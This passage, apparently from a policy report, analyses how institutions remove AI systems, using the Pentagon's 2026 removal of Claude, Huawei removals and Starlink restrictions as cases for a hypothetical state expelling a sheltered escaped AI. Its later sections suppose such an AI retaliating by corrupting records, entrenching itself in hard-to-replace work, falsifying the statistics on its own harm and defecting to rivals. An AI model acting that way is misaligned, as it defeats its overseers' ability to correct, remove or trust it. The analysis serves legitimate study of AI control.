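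If one AI replaces another, relearning could be easier than in Schleswig-Holstein, since staff can instruct both in ordinary language. The difficult part might be replacing what employees had built around the old one, such as saved instructions and automatic reports that appear on no central list, like the Excel macros in Schleswig-Holstein. If people have to take over from the AI instead, they must relearn the work itself. Schleswig-Holstein's clerks didn't have to do that, because they had still made the decisions themselves when they used Word.

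## What happened when the Pentagon removed an AI model?

In late February 2026 the American government ordered its military to stop using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, after a contract dispute with the company. The military then had to remove Claude from its classified networks during a war. This is the closest real case to a state expelling an AI, though it doesn't involve a sheltered AI, since nobody accused Claude of escaping its developers or Anthropic of hiding a system that had.

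American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude was the first AI model that the military approved for classified networks, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. It also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that militaries use to analyse intelligence and choose targets. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

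### The dispute over two limits

That autumn the two sides began discussing a wider rollout on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

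Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

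The Pentagon said it had no intention of using AI in either way, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, argued that law and policy already barred both uses. He added that people ultimately have to trust the military to behave properly, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). A senior official told Axios that it was often unclear what the two categories covered, and thought it unworkable to negotiate each use with the company or to have Claude unexpectedly block one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Defence officials saw this as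 a private company holding a veto over military operations.

The limits were only terms in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

### A threat that the Pentagon carried out

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive systems, and would stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. At the meeting Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he had many other vendors to choose from.

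Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump and Hegseth announced the removal. Before then, a supplier might reasonably have doubted the threat, because a government that is considering forcing a company to keep supplying a product seems to need it.

The Pentagon's threat was real, but it didn't change Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, and the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic also said that giving up the two limits would contradict its values, and no contract would make up for that loss. The invented AI with good offers from other states was in a similar position, since it could ignore the threat of removal even when removal was likely.

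The government went well beyond ending its own purchases. Hegseth's order barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A customer that can frighten away a supplier's other customers can therefore threaten it with losing much more than the value of one contract.

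The same orders show how much the Pentagon still needed its supplier. Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it wasn't helpful during that time. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that any break would need "an orderly replacement".

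### Days for some agencies, months for the military

Civilian agencies moved quickly. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude on the day of the announcement. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks. The health department started to find out what relied on Claude only after the president had ordered its removal. On 2 March, three days after the order, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

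Some defence companies also began moving away from Claude at once. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that an investor in defence start-ups told CNBC that ten of his companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it.

The military had more to replace. On 5 March its chief information officer told every part of the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that he wanted it done "as soon as practical".

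By then the United States was at war with Iran, and the military was reportedly still using Claude in the fighting (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other products (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*).

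In the removal-cost formula, a war raises v, the value of a month's service, so interrupting a service then does more harm. But the Pentagon had justified removing Claude by arguing that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. If that risk was real, keeping Claude would also be most dangerous during a war. Officials may have thought sabotage unlikely, or they may have feared losing Claude more. One expert told Reuters that the continued use was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued the tool.

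### Why some users dragged their feet

Many of the people who had to carry out the removal disliked it. An IT contractor told Reuters that career IT staff "hate this move because they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers were going to lose Claude Code, which many used to write software, and the AI agents they had built to sift through data. Most people complied anyway because "no one wants to end their career over this", one official said.

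Other staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement, one Pentagon technologist said, because they were still using Claude to set up new automated tasks. Parts of the Pentagon were therefore becoming more dependent on the product they had orders to remove. The European mobile operator that renewed its core contract with a high-risk vendor did much the same.

The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly for a different reason, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors faced a similar choice between switching fully to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

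Waiting could be a sensible bet. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contractor can replace Claude now for $10 million, or wait and pay $14 million for a rushed job if the ban stands. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a settlement lifts the ban, the contractor has a 70 per cent chance of paying the $14 million, so waiting costs $9.8 million on average. That is slightly less than replacing Claude now, even though the ban will probably stand.

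The government gave people reasons to expect a settlement. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. According to news reports at about that time, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy the model. American telephone companies had also hesitated to replace Chinese equipment while Washington kept changing its mind.

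### Minutes to swap a model, months to replace a system

Predictions of how long the military would need ranged from about three months to 18 months, partly because people were thinking about different jobs.

Changing the model itself can take minutes. A program that uses an AI model sends it text and gets text back, and a setting in the program identifies which model to use. If the developers planned for several models, they can change that setting and the program will run, but it may not run well. Developers adjust their prompts, the instructions sent to the model, until the model does what they want. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, so somebody has to test them all again.

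Maven contained many prompts and automated tasks that developers had built with Claude Code. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software. The prompts are specific assets in Williamson's sense, since they lose some of their value with any other model. Ordinary software that Claude had helped write was less of a problem, because finished code runs without the model.

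Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, made the longest prediction, saying that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American quotes an expert who calls software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and says that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

People also have to get used to the new model. As Scientific American points out, every AI model fails in its own way. An analyst who has used Claude for a year might know that it sometimes confuses places with similar names, and check for it by habit. The replacement may get the names right but make mistakes with dates. Until the analyst learns this, the new model could cause more errors than the old one even if it is more accurate overall.

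### Ninety per cent by September

On 8 June, more than three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports that in July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September.

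The Pentagon as a whole missed that date. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, about a month after the deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude. The removal took a little over seven months from the president's order.

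Accounts differ on when Claude was removed from Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but people who spoke to the BBC said that Claude was still in Maven shortly before the October announcement. Both could be roughly right. Maven is a large platform, and Palantir might have moved its main functions in the spring or summer while some older automated tasks kept using Claude. One side may also have been wrong. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo that justified its designation, so he had an interest in a smooth removal. The BBC's sources may have had their own reasons to describe a difficult one. The Huawei removals left invoices and regulators' reports that could settle such a question, but the Pentagon has published nothing comparable.

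The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. Michael didn't say whether he was counting programs, users or the amount of text the models process. BT had moved more than 99 per cent of its core traffic off Huawei equipment and still missed its deadline because of the old services that remained.

People also disagree about whether the replacements are worse. In the spring, a contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, according to Michael, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael is not a neutral source, but the models had also changed since the spring. AI companies release new models every few months, so a substitute that is slightly worse in March may be better by September. The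 formula treats W, the loss from a worse substitute, as lasting, but in this case it may have lasted only a few months.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the limits of GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Putting Claude back on the same platform would not have fixed either problem.

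Nobody has published what the removal cost, and much of the cost, such as lost staff time, would be hard to find in a budget. If 10,000 people each lost half an hour a day over 125 working days, they would lose 625,000 hours, worth $50 million at $80 an hour. That would be a quarter of the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement.

### Two courts disagreed, and the removal went on

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on AI and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. She struck down the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two designations. But she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so the ruling didn't oblige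 it to keep Claude.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as a risk after the company refused to lift its limits, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

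The appeals court had declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was at war. The removal therefore continued throughout the lawsuits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

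The San Francisco case also produced evidence about retaliation, R in the formula. The Pentagon argued at first that Anthropic might have a "backdoor" into the models it supplied. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company had no such access. Once Claude is running on the military's systems, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down, or read what users type. A supplier in that position can do very little to a customer that decides to leave, except sue and refuse to sell it the next model.

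### The model that OpenAI had to bring back

A much simpler removal had failed the year before. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users had no data to move or software to rebuild, and the new model did better on most tests. But many had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer style or had built habits around it, and they protested. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days.

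The supplier made this decision, whereas at the Pentagon the customer did. Still, the comparison suggests that technical difficulty doesn't determine whether a removal lasts. The Pentagon's staff had much more to rebuild than ChatGPT's users, and many of them also preferred the old model. But they could be disciplined for using it, while ChatGPT's users could cancel their subscriptions. As far as anyone has reported, the leaders who ordered Claude out didn't rely on it in their own daily work, and they had publicly called the decision final. OpenAI could bring its old model back with little more than some embarrassment and the computing power to run it.

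OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The company said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day by then. Most people had moved to newer models during the six months when they could use either. A host that expected its officials to resist losing an AI might likewise offer the substitute alongside the old system for a while before removing the old one, though it would have to tolerate the AI's misconduct in the meantime.

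### Why the long forecasts were wrong

Removing Claude took more than twice as long as the shortest prediction, but far less than 12 to 18 months. Saunders was describing how long certification *could* take, and agencies can often speed up a procedure when the defence secretary wants it done. The Pentagon may also have had more practice than he allowed for. Anthropic can't update a model that is already in use, so each improvement to Claude had meant installing a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested and approved. Testing a model from OpenAI would involve much of the same work.

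Good substitutes probably mattered more. OpenAI, Google and xAI all sold models that could do most of what Claude did, and staff could give them instructions in ordinary English. A substitute therefore existed from the first day, and people had fairly little to relearn. On those two variables from the earlier cases, this looks much more like German gas than Ukrainian reactor fuel. Even so, the Pentagon had put only one company's model on its most important systems, which Michael called a mistake whatever one thought of Anthropic.

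The military had also not depended on Claude for long. Some agencies had used it since 2024, but Claude Gov had been in use for only 11 months when Trump ordered its removal. The staff who went back to Excel could do so because they had done the same work there a year or two earlier. Their offices still had the spreadsheets, and the people who knew how to use them had not yet retired.

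## How does a sheltered AI differ from an equipment vendor?

Probably the biggest difference is that a sheltered AI would be doing the host's work itself, so it could react when the host decided to expel it. Anthropic, by contrast, had no way to switch off or change the copies of Claude that the Pentagon was removing. There are several other differences, some of which make removal easier.

| | Huawei's equipment | A sheltered AI | Effect |
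|---|---|---|---|
| What the host has to take out | Antennas and routers at thousands of sites | Connections to a few data centres | Lowers the removal cost |
| Substitutes | Ericsson and Nokia | Public models, probably weaker | Lower the cost if they are good enough |
| Response to removal | Can sue, or stop supplying parts | Can act inside the host's systems | Raises the cost |
| Choice of work | Sells what the customer orders | May seek work that is hard to hand over | Raises the cost |
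| Advice on removal | Lobbies under its own name | May help write the official estimate | Raises the estimate, though not the cost itself |
| After removal | Has lost its access | May work for a rival as a copy | Reduces what removal achieves |
| Need for the customer | Wants the sales | Needs chips and protection | Makes the removal threat more frightening |

### No masts to climb

A host replacing its AI would avoid most of what delayed the American carriers. It would need no barges, tower crews or permits for tribal land, because another model could run in the same data centre. The Pentagon replaced Claude in months, while many American carriers were still removing Huawei equipment after six years.

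The saving is mostly in K, the cost of the replacement, and in the time it takes. It shrinks if the AI also runs inside drones or factory machines, because somebody may have to visit each one. The saving also depends on whether other models can do the job, as OpenAI's and Google's could at the Pentagon.

### Starlink, a supplier that can turn the service down

SpaceX, which runs the satellite internet service Starlink, is an example of a supplier that keeps control of its equipment after delivery. Ukraine's soldiers use Starlink terminals to fly drones, aim artillery and communicate. SpaceX can decide where the terminals work, how fast they can move before losing their connection, and which ones connect at all.

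The best-known episode dates from September 2022, when Ukraine planned a drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to disable Starlink coverage there, and that the drones lost their signal and washed ashore. Musk replied that he had refused a request to activate Starlink there, according to DW's *Ukraine* (2023). Isaacson then corrected his account, and Fortune (2023) quotes him saying he had mistakenly thought that Musk first decided the policy on the night of the attack. In the corrected account, Musk refused to extend the service, though both versions rest largely on what Musk told people.

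A second episode that month was more serious, if the reports are right. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), cites three people who say Musk ordered a cut in coverage around Kherson while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said the troops failed to surround a Russian position as a result. Ukraine later recaptured the area. SpaceX calls the report inaccurate but hasn't said which parts are wrong.

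In 2025 the pressure reportedly came from the American government. In *US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals*, Shalal and Roulette cite three sources who say American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's Starlink access while pressing the country for access to its critical minerals. Musk wrote in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing."

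The restrictions of autumn 2026 did affect the fighting. On 14 October Ukraine's military command reported that drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, were losing their connection above 160 kilometres per hour. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026), the limit fell to 60–80 kilometres per hour the next day and then rose again, and several operations failed. At the time, the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Two American officials and a Western one said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior American official denied that the president had made any such request.

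Full service returned on 24 October, but in November Ukraine reported that a limit of 161 kilometres per hour was back. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the limit stopped Ukrainian interceptors from catching Russian drones before they hit electricity substations (Heins, *'I haven't heard that'*, 2026). SpaceX denied making any change, and Zelensky rejected the explanation that the limit was a technical fault (The Straits Times, *Ukraine's Zelenskiy escalates criticism of SpaceX over speed caps*, 2026). Trump said he hadn't heard of any limits. On 24 November Zelensky said they were still in place.

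Ukraine wasn't trying to remove Starlink, so none of these limits punished it for leaving. But they show how finely a supplier that controls a live service can adjust the harm it causes. A speed limit is much less drastic than a blackout, and the supplier can lift it within hours. A supplier's threat is more believable when the punishment is small, just as a host's threat to remove its AI from one port is more believable than a threat to remove it from all of them.

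Ukraine also had trouble finding out who was responsible. NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* cites a Telegraph report that Musk initiated the October limits, while Musk said such decisions belong to the American military or the president. A host whose customs system slowed down during a dispute might likewise be unable to tell whether the slowdown was a fault or a warning.

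### Why retaliation matters even if it never comes

In the customs example, the $1 billion cost of removing the AI didn't include retaliation. The expected cost of retaliation, R, is the chance that it happens multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose officials see a 15 per cent chance that the AI would corrupt the import records on its way out, and that this would cost the country $2 billion. Then R is $300 million, and the removal cost rises to $1.3 billion. If the AI's misconduct costs the treasury $1.2 billion over five years, the risk of retaliation means that removal is no longer worthwhile.

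So the AI stays, and the records are never touched. The $300 million changes the decision even though it appears in no budget. The AI doesn't have to make a threat, because the officials can imagine the damage themselves. They can't find out whether 15 per cent was the right figure without ordering the removal. Similarly, Germany may have gone easier on Russia over Ukraine because it feared losing gas, before it had lost any.

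The American government briefly faced this in 2025, when Trump threatened during a public quarrel to end government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to decommission the SpaceX spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had felt they had to examine whether it counted as notice to end the contract, according to Daily Asian Age's reprint. SpaceX had about $22 billion in government contracts, so carrying out the threat could have hurt the company badly too.

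A sheltered AI's threat could lack credibility for a similar reason. Once the host has cut it off, the AI gains nothing directly by corrupting the records. It might still do so to frighten its next host, or prepare the damage in advance in the hope that the host would take it back. But appearing willing to corrupt records when removed also makes the AI seem more dangerous to keep. If that raises the officials' estimate of future harm by more than $100 million, removal is worthwhile again, even at $1.3 billion.

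The host can also limit the damage by keeping copies of the records on disconnected computers. If the copies would halve the loss to $1 billion, R falls to $150 million and the removal cost falls to $1.15 billion. That is less than the $1.2 billion of misconduct, so the threat to remove the AI becomes credible again.

The risk of retaliation also makes it harder to replace the AI gradually. American carriers kept their Huawei networks running while they built new ones. If the customs AI worked honestly until its substitute was ready, the host could avoid most of the $300 million it would otherwise lose to interruption. But this gives an AI that knows it is being replaced months in which to do harm. A host that doesn't trust it that far has to cut it off before the substitute is ready and accept bad service while the substitute improves.

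### Seeking work that is hard to hand over

Ordinary vendors also make themselves hard to leave. They may sell the first year at a loss to win a customer they can overcharge later, as in Farrell and Klemperer's model. They may store the customer's work in formats that only their own products read properly, which was part of Schleswig-Holstein's trouble with Microsoft.

A vendor usually has to get the customer to buy each new product. An AI already working in a ministry could volunteer for new tasks, and it might have some say in how it does them. Suppose two tasks are each worth $10 million a year to the ministry. If the AI were removed, people could take over the first within a month but would need two years to relearn the second. If they recovered at a steady rate, the lost work would cost the ministry about $0.4 million for the first task and $10 million for the second. An AI that wanted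 to stay would prefer the second, although the ministry's accounts would show the same value for both.

A sheltered AI would have a motive to make itself indispensable, since an escaped AI needs shelter. But an AI that only wanted to be helpful might also offer to take on the hardest work, and the ministry couldn't easily tell the two apart. Suppliers can become indispensable without planning to. SpaceX provided Ukraine's first Starlink terminals early in the war, after a cyberattack had disrupted another satellite operator. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, many of them gifts from Poland, the United States and Germany. An emergency, a good product and generous allies are enough to explain how Ukraine came to depend on Starlink.

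A host can protect itself without working out the AI's motives. Officials could choose the AI's tasks themselves and hand one over only after another system, or a trained team, has shown that it can do the same work. They would lose some of the benefit they took the AI in for, and a government in a hurry might decide that it couldn't wait.

### An adviser on its own removal

Ministries already have reasons to overstate what losing a supplier would cost them. A sheltered AI could add its own bias to theirs. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU published its estimate under its own name, so readers could allow for its interest in the result. But an AI that helps a customs service with its paperwork might draft an estimate that the service sends to the cabinet as its own.

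A sheltered AI might also supply the figures for the harm of keeping it. If the customs AI compiles the smuggling statistics, it could report a loss of $8 million a month when the true figure is $20 million. Over five years, the cabinet would then compare the $1 billion cost of removal with $480 million of harm instead of $1.2 billion. Nobody would order the removal because it would seem to cost more than the harm it prevented. To guard against this, a host would need figures from people or systems that don't rely on the AI, such as inspectors who open a random sample of containers.

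Users can also defend a supplier without its encouragement. In February 2026 Russia's internet regulator slowed down Telegram, a messaging app that the authorities disliked because they didn't control it. Russian units used the app to share coordinates and drone footage, although it was never officially part of military communications. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes how the military's lobbying led to a public debate of a kind now rare in Russia. The authorities agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone to give the armed forces more time to move to a state-promoted app.

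If soldiers could get the Kremlin to delay action against a messaging app, officials might win a similar delay for an AI that does half their work. The AI would also talk to them every day and could help each of them write an objection. Their success would depend on their rank, since the Pentagon staff who liked Claude couldn't save it. A sheltered AI would gain more from being useful to a president's closest advisers than to ten thousand clerks.

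A cooperative AI could also make its own removal cheaper by documenting its work and training its replacement better than any vendor could. But a host has the least reason to expect such help from an AI it is expelling for misconduct.

### Copies, and the rival next door

Once an operator has replaced the last Huawei antenna and the software behind it, Huawei has no way into that network. Expelling an AI may achieve less, because a copy can survive elsewhere. The host should therefore compare the removal cost only with the harm that removal would prevent. Suppose the customs AI costs the treasury $1.2 billion through smuggling, and that after its expulsion a copy abroad would keep advising the smugglers, costing the treasury $300 million. Removal then prevents $900 million of harm but costs $1 billion, so the host's threat to expel the AI is no longer credible, even though the removal cost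 hasn't changed.

The copy might also go to work for an enemy, which would want to know how the host's navy moves its fuel. The host would lose the AI's help just as the enemy gained it, and both changes could shift the balance between them in the enemy's favor.

Starlink offers some evidence of what such a shift might do, because both armies used it for a time. Russian troops had obtained terminals through third countries. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, Russian developers began adding them to drones in large numbers in early 2026, which extended the drones' range and threatened Ukraine's supply lines. In February SpaceX and Ukraine agreed on a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX began shutting off the rest. Between 11 and 15 February Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres,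 its largest gains in over two and a half years, according to an Agence France-Presse analysis published by RNZ (2026).

The timing suggests that losing Starlink hurt the Russians but doesn't prove that it caused their losses. Russia had also slowed down Telegram that week, and its army still had radios and fibre-optic cables. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency rather than a collapse of command.

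A host may have less reason to worry about defection if the AI can copy itself freely, because the rival might already have a copy and expelling the host's would not strengthen it. The AI's knowledge of the host would also go out of date once it could no longer see the host's files. And the rival might hesitate to take in an AI that had just cheated its previous protector, though governments have accepted defectors with worse records, and a state that was losing a war might take the AI anyway.

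### Which side needs the other more?

SpaceX can do without Ukraine as a customer, but a sheltered AI might have no other state willing to take it in. If so, even a small chance of removal might deter it from misbehaving. Removing the AI would be no easier, but the host might never have to do it. The deterrent disappears once removal is certain, because the AI then has nothing more to lose.

The AI's need may also be easy to meet, since a trained model runs on only a few processors. By then the host could need much more from the AI, especially if its own staff no longer know how to do the work.

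The balance depends most on how good the substitutes are, and the Pentagon's experience may be misleading on this point. A state that shelters an escaped AI risks sanctions, the anger of other governments and the AI's own misconduct. It would probably not accept these risks for a model no better than one it could license from a company or download free. States would therefore tend to shelter AIs with no equal substitute, for which W, the loss from a worse replacement, is high from the first day.

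Starlink is closer to this situation than Claude was. Eutelsat, a European satellite operator, offered to help Ukraine in 2025 and said it could match Starlink's coverage and signal delay in Europe. But its low-orbit network had 600 satellites, compared with about 7,000 for Starlink, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Reuters* (2025). Four years after the reported shutdown at Kherson, Ukraine still depended on Starlink heavily enough for a speed limit to disrupt its air defences. The limits did give customers a reason to leave. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Ukraine was finding workarounds and its NATO allies wanted their own systems.

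Public AI models may catch up faster than satellite networks because they don't have to be launched into orbit. In the customs example, the worse substitute cost the treasury $5 million a month for five years. If public models closed that gap steadily within a year, the loss would be $30 million and the whole removal would cost $730 million instead of $1 billion. But this assumes that the sheltered AI doesn't improve. If it improves as fast as the public models, the gap stays open and the host loses the full $300 million.

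## How quickly do institutions come to depend on AI, and can that be undone?

A good substitute helps only if an institution can get through the switch, which depends on how much its staff can still do without the AI. How often they use the AI isn't enough to determine that. An institution depends on an AI if losing the AI would push its output below an acceptable level and it couldn't soon restore that output.

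Suppose two customs offices each handle 1,000 shipments a day and need to clear at least 800. The first uses an AI for every shipment, but it doesn't depend on the AI, because its officers could clear 850 by hand tomorrow. The second uses an AI for only 300 shipments, all of them chemical cargoes that nobody on its staff can assess any more. Without the AI, it could clear only 700 shipments a day until it had trained someone, which would take two years. The second office therefore depends on AI even though it uses it much less than the first.

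The acceptable level can also change. If the first office becomes so fast that importers double their shipments, 850 a day is no longer enough, even though the officers haven't forgotten anything.

### From 80,000 users to 1.7 million

Most published figures count use, and by that measure institutions can adopt AI very fast. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its staff in December 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June, out of 3.5 million people. By 1 September the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). The share of the workforce seems to have risen from 43 to 57 per cent over the summer, but more than half of that increase comes from the smaller workforce figure.

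Michael said adoption was fast because people already used AI in their private lives and only needed access at work. Most of his examples of how they use it are paperwork, such as job descriptions and annual reports to Congress. He said AI could cut the time needed to draft one report from 200 hours to five. Without AI, staff would have to find the other 195 hours or send the report late, which would be inconvenient but hardly an emergency. He said specialists still draw up target lists without AI, although AI can help decide when to strike.

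An institution can come to depend on AI by using it instead of filling vacancies. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon official, had asked a short-staffed team to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil. The team came back about a week later and called it their best report in five years. A manager who sees that result has less reason to fill the team's vacancies. If the jobs stay empty long enough, the team may no longer be able to write the report without the AI.

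Managers also require some of the use. One official told Vincent that he makes his staff run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him, partly so that they learn. Another official, the one who could do four hours' work in 20 minutes with Claude at home, warned against overselling the military's progress. That official's complaint suggests that many of the 1.7 million users would lose fairly little if GenAI.mil disappeared.

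That official also said it was impossible to build agents, AI programs that carry out a task in several steps. But DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that defence staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform. The two accounts may define "agent" differently, since some people would count a saved set of instructions for filling in a travel form. Even simple agents could matter more for dependence than the number of users, because each contains somebody's solution to a recurring problem, like the Excel macros in Schleswig-Holstein.

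At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform alongside Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Someone who only asks questions can easily switch to another model. But ChatGPT's military version also lets staff build customized assistants, which they might have to rebuild if OpenAI left. Having three suppliers doesn't reduce the Pentagon's dependence on AI in general, but it would help a host that wants to expel one particular AI.

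### What the AI companies' figures show

AI companies rely on their own products far more than governments do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share doesn't measure how well engineers could work without Claude. Those who let it write their code may still be fully able to write it themselves, at least for a while.

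Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). It is much lower than the share of code, so the code figure probably overstates how much of the whole job Claude does. Claude also helps to measure its own importance, because the estimate relies partly on its ratings.

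OpenAI reported in November on the research tasks that its staff give to agents. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

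These rates don't measure what would happen without the agents. An agent that finishes a three-hour task saves a researcher three hours, but the researcher could usually still do the task. A survey in the same report comes closer to measuring dependence. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, that answer means six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so losing the agents would cut a team's output by 40 per cent.

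An outside estimate for Anthropic is of similar size. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks. If AI assistance explained all of the increase, removing it would slow progress by 47 per cent (33 to 64 per cent across METR's range of uncertainty). METR thinks AI probably explains most of the increase, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

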